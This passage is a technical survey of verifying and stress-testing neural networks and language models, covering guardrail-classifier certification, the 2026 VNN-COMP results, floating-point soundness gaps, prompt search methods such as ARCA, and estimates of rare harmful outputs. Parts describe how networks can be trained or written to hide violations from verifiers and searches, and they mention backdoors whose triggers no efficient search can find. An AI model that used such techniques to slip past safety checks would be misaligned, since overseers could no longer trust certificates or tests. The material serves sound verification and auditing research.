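The experiments of Shi and colleagues show how quickly the bounds weaken with depth. They trained transformers with one to three layers to label reviews as positive or negative. For ten reviews, they changed the vector of one word at a time and computed how far it could move before the proof failed. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement to find the nearest one that changed the label. These are their averages for reviews from the website Yelp, as straight-line distances:

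| Layers | Distance certified with intervals | Distance certified with linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The distance to the nearest word that changes the label stays almost the same as depth increases, but the distance certified with linear bounds falls to about a seventh. With intervals it falls by a factor of several hundred for each layer. Loose bounds may not explain the whole gap, because a vector between two words could change the label at a shorter distance than any actual word does. The decline was slower on film reviews, where linear bounds for three layers still certified 29 percent of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, compared with 7 percent on Yelp. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a much larger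 transformer released by Google in 2018, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

By 2026, Liu and colleagues had certified models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a four-layer compact version of BERT. They still changed only one word's vector at a time. In a one-layer model, their method certified about the same distance as the 2020 method. With six layers, it certified up to 3.6 times the distance, because a tighter bound on each product helps more when there are more layers. These are among the largest complete transformers with published bounds of this kind, but they all choose between two labels and don't generate text.

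Xie and Alanwar have certified much longer inputs for state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. These models read text into a memory of fixed size. In some of them, each number h in the memory becomes ah + u when the model reads a token, where a is between 0 and 1. This update involves no rotation, so carrying intervals from one step to the next adds no error beyond that in the bounds on a and u. Suppose a is always 0.9 and u can vary by 0.1 in either direction. Then h stays within 1 of its central value, because 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, and this bound holds at every step, so a single calculation can cover texts of every length.

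Xie and Alanwar used this to certify small document classifiers for inputs where a passage is repeated any number of times before the document, with slightly different word vectors in each copy. They also derived a bound for every possible text made from a given set of tokens, which is much closer to a claim about all prompts. But in their tests, this bound was informative mainly when the set contained a single token, because with more tokens the intervals usually became too wide to prove anything.

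### Boxes that contain more than text

Bound propagation needs a continuous region, such as all vectors within some distance of a point, but prompts are discrete. A model replaces each token with a fixed vector from a table, and nearly all vectors correspond to no token. To cover two synonyms, a verifier draws a box around both vectors and bounds the network's outputs over the whole box.

Suppose a model used vectors of only two numbers, and two synonyms were at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 0), which may not correspond to any word. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. A box around two tokens that differ in every coordinate has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, or about 10²³¹, and only two of them are the tokens themselves.

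A proof for the whole box is still valid for every text inside it. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the bounds may be loose or the network may misbehave at a point in the box that no prompt can reach. If the region is so small that a word can move by only 0.072, and no other word is that close, the certificate covers exactly one text, and running the model once on that text would have been enough.

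A claim about every prompt needs a box that contains every token's vector at every position. This box is far larger than any region in the experiments above, where the bounds already fail if changing a single word moves its vector too far. Listing the tokens one by one would avoid covering the empty space between their vectors. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for one attention head when each token comes from a list. But the next layer's input vectors depend on the whole text, so the number of cases multiplies. With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there are 10²⁰ texts.

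A language model also generates its response one token at a time. Bounds on the logits can prove that greedy decoding picks the same next token for every input in a region, and the verifier can then append that token and continue. If the bounds leave two tokens possible, the verifier has to follow both continuations, and the number of branches can double with every further token.

### Verifying only the last step of a guardrail

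Many companies use a second model, called a guardrail classifier, to block harmful text going into or coming out of a language model. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers catch everything in a region of harmful content. They trained three classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They avoided the problems of depth and word vectors by ignoring most of the network and defining the region over the vectors that the transformer's last layer produces, each of which summarizes a whole exchange between a user and a model.

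Only one calculation remains after that point. The classifier multiplies the summary vector x by weights w, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) to get a score between 0 and 1. It flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold τ. Over a box in which each coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the smallest possible value before the sigmoid is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

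The worst point takes the lowest value of each coordinate with a positive weight and the highest value of each coordinate with a negative weight. The sigmoid is increasing, so if σ(z_min) is above τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. This is the interval formula for a single linear layer. The formula is exact in this case because each coordinate appears only once. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates.

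To build the boxes, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic exchanges from a public dataset through each classifier and collected the summary vectors. They drew one box around all the vectors and rotated it to fit as tightly as possible. They then grouped the vectors into clusters and drew a smaller box around each cluster. They tested two thresholds, one that best separated harmful from harmless examples and a stricter one, low enough to flag every harmful example in a small test set. For all three classifiers and both thresholds, they found a violation with the single box and with the set of smaller boxes. They reported only one verdict for each set of smaller boxes, so we don't know how many of those boxes contained a violation.

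They also fitted bell curves to the vectors in place of boxes. A linear layer turns a bell curve into another bell curve, with some mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that a random point from it scores above the threshold is

1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − μ) / s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With several bell curves, the result is their weighted average.

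| Classifier | Share above the best-separating threshold | Share above the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

For Llama the two thresholds were the same. The stricter threshold improved BERT's results, but it also raised the number of harmless exchanges BERT flagged on the test set from 6 out of 100 to 59.

These percentages describe random points from the fitted curves, which are only a model of where harmful exchanges lie. Under the stricter threshold of 0.13, BERT's share was 100 percent after rounding, yet one of the 10,000 toxic exchanges scored only 0.070 and would have passed. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. The percentages therefore don't bound the probability that a harmful prompt gets through.

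The violations in the boxes are just as hard to interpret. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a violating point back into a prompt, because the summary vector compresses the whole text. The worst point combines the extreme value of every coordinate, and there may be no text that produces it. Some of the boxes also contained harmless exchanges. In a test on examples not used to build the boxes, GPT-2's single box contained 83 percent of the harmful ones but also many of the harmless ones, so a low score somewhere in that box might be correct.

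To show that the failures were real, Kezins and colleagues looked at the scores of the toxic exchanges themselves. The lowest were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the thresholds. These failures come from text that anyone can read and test again, but they also make the result for the single box predictable. A box drawn around all 10,000 vectors includes the ones that score too low, so testing the exchanges was enough to show that it contained a violation. The smaller boxes might be more informative, since clustering can leave out unusual vectors, but their violating points have no known text either.

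Even if a box had contained no violation, the proof would have covered only the exchanges whose vectors fall inside it. A new vector falls outside if even one coordinate is beyond the box's range, and Llama's vectors have thousands of coordinates. In the test on new examples, 77 percent of the harmful exchanges fell outside Llama's single box.

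## Complete verification by splitting into cases

The best straight-line bound on the two-unit network was 0.75, because one pair of lines had to cover every x from −1 to 1. Splitting the range at x = 0, where ReLU(x) switches on, gives two easier problems. If x is at most 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) equals x and only the other unit needs a line. Its input, 2x − 1, now lies between −1 and 1, and the lower line α(2x − 1) gives

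f(x) ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every x. The upper bounds for the two cases are therefore 0 and 0.5. Both are below 0.6, so the forbidden token never has the higher logit.

The slope still matters, because CROWN's fixed rule would set α to 1 in the second case and give a bound of 1. The verifier would then have to split again at x = 0.5, where the other unit switches on. After that split, f(x) is exactly x on one side and 1 − x on the other, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate anything. Enough splits always remove the need for approximation in a ReLU network, which is why the method is complete. If the permitted token's logit had been 0.4, the claim would have been false, and the same splits would have led to the counterexample x = 0.5.

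### Three ways to organize the search

Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases. It takes one case, computes bounds and discards the case if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit, one whose input could still be positive or negative, and replaces the case with two new ones, one with the unit on and one with it off. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds an input that violates the property.

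The leading program of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. Alpha stands for the adjustable slopes, and beta for the way the program uses splits. When a unit deep inside the network is on, its input z is at least 0, but this condition rarely divides the box of network inputs into two smaller boxes. The program therefore adds βz, with β at least 0, to the expression it is maximizing. This term cannot lower the expression where z is at least 0, so the maximum is still a correct upper bound for that case. A positive β lowers the expression where z is negative, so points outside the case have less effect on the bound. The program adjusts β together with the slopes.

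Mixed-integer programming describes the whole network with linear inequalities, plus one variable a for each undecided unit that can only be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z between l and u and output y, the inequalities are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the inequalities force y to equal z, and if a is 0, they force y to be 0. A general optimization program such as Gurobi can then search for the input that gives a forbidden token the highest logit. It first lets a take fractional values, which gives the same upper line as CROWN for each unit, and then splits into a = 0 and a = 1 where necessary. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN computes tight values of l and u and passes the inequalities to such a solver.

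Satisfiability solving treats each unit's on-off state as a true-or-false variable. The solver sets some of these variables, then uses linear arithmetic to check whether any input fits those settings and produces a forbidden output. If none does, it records which settings conflict. In the two-unit network, ReLU(x) cannot be off while ReLU(2x − 1) is on, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. The solver records this conflict and never tries that combination again. In a network with hundreds of units, one conflict can eliminate an enormous number of cases. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, works this way.

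### Why the number of cases can double

Fixing one unit often settles others, as when choosing x ≤ 0 in the example switched off both units. In the worst case, however, fixing a unit leaves all the others undecided, so each split doubles the number of open cases. Twenty undecided units can then produce about a million cases, and fifty about 10¹⁵. Because the problem is NP-complete, probably no method can avoid this kind of growth on every network.

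The growth depends partly on how the network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote a program, Relusplitter, that turns settled units into undecided ones without changing what the network computes. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

If a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead. Halving each input's range gives 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but about a billion for 30. Smooth functions such as softmax have no on and off states, so verifiers split the range of a number inside the network and bound each part separately. The function never becomes exactly linear on any part, and a claim that is only just true may need an unlimited number of splits.

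The natural way to split a set of prompts is to divide the set of tokens allowed at each position. Gemma 4 has 262,144 (2¹⁸) output entries, so 18 halvings narrow one position to a single token, and 360 narrow a 20-token prompt to a single prompt. Splitting completely produces one case for each prompt, so it is faster than testing every prompt only if the bounds settle large sets of prompts early. Current bounds on transformers are too loose to do this.

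### The 2026 competition

The competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, in 24 sets that at least half of the participants had voted for. The 13 verifiers ran on cloud machines of equal cost. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned none for an inconclusive result, and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers then rescaled the points so that every set counted equally.

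| Program | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the instances, but that figure depends heavily on which instances were included. Almost a third came from safeNLP, a set of very small text classifiers, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled all of them. Of the 209 instances it did not settle, 77 came from a set of transformers that contributed only 200 instances.

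SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, shows how much a verifier can do without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients. If that fails, it tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN bounds, then stops. It settled instances in only 16 of the 24 sets, so the totals in the table exaggerate its disadvantage. On those 16 sets, it found 1,007 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,087, but only 544 proofs to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,607. A simple search was enough to find most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than SuperSimple's methods.

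Splitting accounts for only part of the difference. Alpha-beta-CROWN also uses other techniques to tighten its bounds, and it ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which SuperSimple did not. The difference also depends on the choice of instances. The creators of two sets of image classifiers had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining instances, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 266. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 121.

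Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of Anthropic's AI coding tool, Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with the tool in two months. It combines several known methods with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. It settled 98 percent as many instances as the winner, with no incorrect results. Stony Brook's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh with 58 incorrect results, although it ran without a graphics processor.

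### Network size and the range of inputs

The number of weights and other parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. These are alpha-beta-CROWN's results on five of the sets:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
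| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

VGG16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million. But each of its 18 properties covers only limited changes to one image. Some allow a single pixel to change, and others allow every pixel to change within a set range. The proofs don't establish how VGG16 classifies images in general. The drone controller is about half a million times smaller, yet only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. These properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible positions and movements rather than limited changes to one example, which may be why they are harder to prove.

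The vision transformers classify small images and have two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their creators deliberately kept them small and replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation. Each color value in an image could change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image. Even so, the winning program could not settle 77 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit for each.

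Complete methods have nevertheless improved greatly on small networks. The aircraft set uses the same 300-unit networks that Katz and colleagues tested in 2017. Their program took from seconds to days on each property and failed to finish some of them. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and many took about two seconds.

Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easier to verify. Certified training computes bounds during training and rewards the network for keeping them tight. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5 percent) timed out, and those alone took 35 days of computing. The network with the most timeouts, at 14 percent, classified 85 percent of test images correctly, but the program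 could prove only 60 percent both correct and safe from changes of up to 2/255. A narrower version classified 84 percent correctly, but the program could certify 66 percent. Today's language models are trained in the ordinary way, which does nothing to keep bounds tight.

None of the sets that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a generative language model. One includes networks that generate road images, but from only five numbers. A second network estimates the distance to a vehicle from each image, and the property concerns that distance. The safeNLP classifiers work on text, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs don't cover that step. Another set, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, has no published description. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties, so none of them was proved, whatever the network does.

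### How a proof can be wrong

For most competition instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox has 204 proofs by this standard, although its author, Sarthak Das, describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The program samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and may conclude that no violation exists if it finds none.

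A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody refuted any of them, so ACT received full points. But the set's creators had removed the instances for which their own search found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had 10 incorrect results on other sets. The competition results don't show whether ACT's result on this set is an advance or an error.

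The counts of incorrect results combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new verifier, had the most, with 955. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Alpha-beta-CROWN's one incorrect result was probably a bad counterexample too, because no other program settled that instance, so none could have refuted a proof. Errors also occur on tiny networks, such as those in safeNLP, which accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results.

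Errors can also come from software that the verifier depends on. Brix, Bak and colleagues describe an example in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The verifier Marabou translates a verification problem into constraints and can pass them to the solver Gurobi. If Gurobi reports that no input satisfies the constraints, Marabou reports that no counterexample exists. On the vision transformers, Gurobi sometimes reported that no input satisfied the constraints for instances that should have had counterexamples. The alpha-beta-CROWN team noticed the problem, and Marabou's developers began looking for a fix.

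A verifier without bugs can still certify a claim that is false of the network as it runs, because most verifiers treat the network as a formula over the real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with downward rounding, working from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

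Suppose a network calculates a permitted token's logit with this sum, and the forbidden token's logit is always 0.5. In exact arithmetic, the permitted token's logit is always 1, so greedy decoding never writes the forbidden token. A computer that adds from left to right gets 0 instead, so greedy decoding always writes the forbidden token. A correct proof about real numbers would still certify this network as safe. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme sum, but a dishonest developer could insert one.

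A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor. To cover the deployed network, the proof must also allow for that network's rounding errors, which a large enough margin would do. In the two-unit example, the upper bound is 0.5 and the permitted logit is 0.6, so rounding would have to change the difference between the logits by more than 0.1 to reverse the outcome. On a shared server, the order of additions can vary from one request to the next, so the margin must be large enough for every order the server might use.

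Another approach is to verify the program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems written in the programming language C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and runs eight general software verifiers on them. The largest of these networks has about 1/800 as many parameters as VGG16. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for a different kind of certificate, based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

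Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that met the conditions to within a small tolerance, so one program could correctly prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted range. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organizers recalculated the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid. If it missed them by no more than 10⁻⁴, the program still received full points, but the organizers did not use its counterexample to penalize anyone else's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recalculated output contains rounding errors too, so a counterexample close to the boundary may be valid on one system and invalid on another.

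### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is such a large and complicated program that verifying it directly would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output its proof, and a much simpler program called a proof checker can confirm it, so only the checker has to be free of bugs.

For a ReLU network, the proof consists of the tree of cases and a short piece of arithmetic for each case at the end of a branch. The arithmetic relies on Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there is always a way to multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0.6 < 0.5. The two-unit example needs four cases to show that f(x) is never above 0.6:

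| ReLU(x) | ReLU(2x − 1) | What a counterexample would need | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 > 0.6 | 0 > 0.6 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and 2x − 1 ≥ 0 | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0 |
| on | off | x > 0.6 and 2x − 1 ≤ 0 | 0.6 < x ≤ 0.5 |
| on | on | 1 − x > 0.6 and 2x − 1 ≥ 0 | 0.5 ≤ x < 0.4 |

In the third row, for example, the verifier would record the multiplier 1/2 for the inequality 2x − 1 ≤ 0, which turns it into x ≤ 0.5. The checker confirms that the rows cover every combination and that each calculation is right. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers.

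Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so rounding could affect the check too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote an independent checker in Imandra, a language that lets programmers prove their code is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

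The main drawback is the computing resources that proofs require. They can be extremely large, because a difficult property may need a huge number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that storing them takes up memory, and that verifiers have to turn off some of their time-saving techniques because the proof format does not support them. It proposes proving the property for a simplified network, and then separately proving that the simplified network's possible outputs include all those of the original. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier recorded during its search but did not need. Their best method made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time.

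VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, though its organizers name this as a long-term goal. A checked proof would guard against bugs in the verifier, but if it describes the network in real numbers, it does not cover rounding in the deployed system. Most claims about sampled text can only be given probabilistic guarantees, and the verifiers that give them do not yet produce proofs that can be checked this way. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that checking their results will require formal libraries of probability theory, making it considerably harder than adding up inequalities.

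## Searching for a counterexample, and what a failed search shows

A counterexample settles the question at once, so many verifiers look for one before they compute any bounds. Falsification treats this search as an optimization problem. It needs a score for how close an input comes to producing the forbidden output. Under greedy decoding, the natural score is the margin between the forbidden token's logit and the highest logit of any other token:

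m(x) = z_forbidden(x) − max z_other(x)

The model writes the forbidden token when the margin m(x) is above zero. The margin shows which changes to a harmless input bring the model closer to writing the token, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives the same result for every harmless input.

If we lower the permitted token's logit to 0.4 in the two-unit network from earlier, the margin becomes f(x) − 0.4, which is positive for x between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random x, calculates the slope of the margin and takes a small step in the direction that increases it. If a step leaves the permitted range, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point. A search from x = 0.2 moves right and one from x = 0.9 moves left, and both soon reach a counterexample. At x = −0.5 both units are off, so the slope is zero and a search that starts there cannot move.

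Half of all starting points lie on this flat stretch, so a single search from a random point fails half the time even though counterexamples exist. If we run ten such searches, all ten fail about one time in a thousand. Larger networks also have local peaks, where every small step lowers the score although a higher peak exists elsewhere. Nobody knows in advance how many restarts a given network needs.

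### Searching over text

Gradient search suits images because color values, unlike tokens, can change slightly. The slope at a token's vector describes the effect of very small movements, and the nearest other token may be too far away for the slope to be reliable.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, gave an early general method for text. They search for a prompt x and a response o together. The response must be the model's greedy response to the prompt, and the pair must score highly on an objective φ(x, o) that describes what the auditor is looking for, such as a French prompt with an English response. The greedy response jumps from one text to another as the prompt changes, so it has no slope to follow. The search therefore maximizes

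φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term rises as the model becomes more likely to write o. Once P(o | x) is above 0.5, o must be the greedy response. The probability is a product of factors that are never above 1, so every factor must be above 0.5, and no other token can be more likely at any step. In practice, o was often the greedy response at much lower probabilities.

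The search program ARCA changes one token at a time and keeps the rest fixed. It uses gradients to rank the possible replacements roughly, then runs the model on the most promising ones, because scoring every replacement exactly would take one run for each token in the vocabulary. An alternative called GBDA replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts those probabilities continuously, and finally picks the most probable token at each position. The resulting text can score differently from the blend of tokens that GBDA optimized.

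ARCA found more examples than GBDA did on the behaviors that Jones and colleagues tested. Many of its prompts are ones few human testers would try. For example, a search for prompts that make GPT-2 produce the name of the US senator Ed Markey found "Russia USPS chairman". Prompts that caused failures in GPT-2 often caused similar ones in the larger GPT-3. Such a search tries only a tiny part of the possible prompts, even when it finds nothing.

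### Counterexamples planted where search misses them

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured how badly a strong search can fail. To expose bugs in verifiers, they trained networks with known counterexamples and hid those counterexamples from standard search methods.

The researchers built 26 small classifiers with 10 to 75 inputs. For each classifier, they chose ten random inputs, drew a box of permitted changes around each, and picked a point near the edge of each box where they would train the network to give the wrong answer. The training had two conflicting goals. The network had to choose the wrong class at the planted points, but training stopped rewarding the error once the margin reached 0.01, because larger margins made the points easier for a search to find. The network also had to choose the right class at the points that PGD found during training, including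 those from the previous 300 passes through the data.

All 260 planted points became real counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues then searched each box with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of search methods. They found a counterexample in 54 of the boxes with planted points and none in the other 206. They also found none in 260 boxes without planted points. So at least 206 of the 466 failed searches, or 44 percent, missed a counterexample.

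The counterexamples occupy very little space. In one network with 25 inputs, each allowed to vary by 0.5 in either direction, the planted points were on average 0.00026 away from a point the network classified correctly. A cube extending that far from a planted point in every direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed input space. The region of wrong answers may extend further in some directions, but random sampling has almost no chance of hitting a region anywhere near that small.

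The 44 percent figure shows that five million steps of gradient search can miss a counterexample that exists. It doesn't measure how often ordinary networks contain hidden counterexamples, because these networks were trained to hide them. A dishonest developer could train a network like this. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier are worse, because under standard assumptions no efficient search can find their triggers.

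Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested reported proofs of properties that the planted points violate. Two of them, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that mishandled layers that average neighboring values. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The exact cause of the errors in the third, the 2023 version of Marabou, remains unknown. On most of the other planted instances, the verifiers reached no verdict within 100 seconds. When set to split the input ranges, alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples in three of the nine network designs, all in boxes where the search methods PGD and AutoAttack had found none.

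The alpha-beta-CROWN team later submitted a version of the set to the annual competition. Every instance in that version had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The original set also includes boxes without planted points, to keep developers from assuming every property is false.

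### What a run of clean tests supports

Random testing can support a claim that a directed search can't, namely a limit on how often failures occur. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed distribution, and each draw has the same unknown probability p of producing a forbidden response. The chance that all n responses are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

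p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a limit of 0.3 percent, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion. If the true rate were above the limit, the tester would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. This is weaker than a proof, because an unlucky tester can get a limit that is too low.

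When some trials fail, testers can use a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the failure rate at which testers would see at least the observed number of failures 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which they would see that number or fewer 2.5 percent of the time. With 10 failures in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 0.1 percent and the interval runs from 0.048 to 0.18 percent. With no failures in n trials, the upper end is about 3.7/n, which is higher than 3/n because the interval allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

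Both limits apply only to prompts drawn from the tester's distribution, not to prompts an attacker chooses. If one prompt in a million always produces the forbidden response, a test of 1,000 random prompts will find no failures 99.9 percent of the time. The rule doesn't cover prompts that testers picked because they looked promising, since those are not random draws. It also fails if developers fix the failures they found and retest the model on the same prompts, because they have fitted the model to those prompts.

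### Rare responses to a single prompt

When a model samples its responses, a tester can also draw many responses to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful requests and five open models already trained to refuse them. They collected one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 sampled responses at temperature 1. A separate model judged which responses were harmful.

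| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single greedy response is a poor guide to what sampling can produce. But the last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labeled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 percent of safe requests would have at least one response labeled harmful among 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors. For each request with no harmful response in 10,000, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the chance of a harmful response, but this also relies on the judge's labels.

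Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then correct for the alteration. If P is the original model's distribution and Q is the copy's, the estimate from k responses y₁, …, yₖ to a prompt x is

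(1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · Pₓ(yᵢ) / Qₓ(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response with probability one in a million, and the copy gives it half the time. About 250 of 500 responses from the copy will be harmful. Each counts as 0.000002, so the average over all 500 is 0.000001, the right answer. Ordinary sampling would need millions of responses to see the event at all.

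This estimate is correct on average over many runs, provided that the copy can produce every response the original can. A single run can still be wrong. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful response that the copy almost never gives, the sample will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. In the experiments, the method needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. For probabilities below about one in 10,000, ordinary sampling is too imprecise to check the method.

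Angell and colleagues used the lower-compute estimates to test how much a prompt's wording matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, about two million times higher. When they directly sampled responses to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful responses did appear sooner.

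### Estimating what sampling is too slow to see

Under greedy decoding, the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the share of random prompts that make a model write a particular token next, when that share is too small to measure by ordinary testing. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or common English words in random order. To find the true shares, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. For each pairing of model and prompt type, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually not produce the target token even once.

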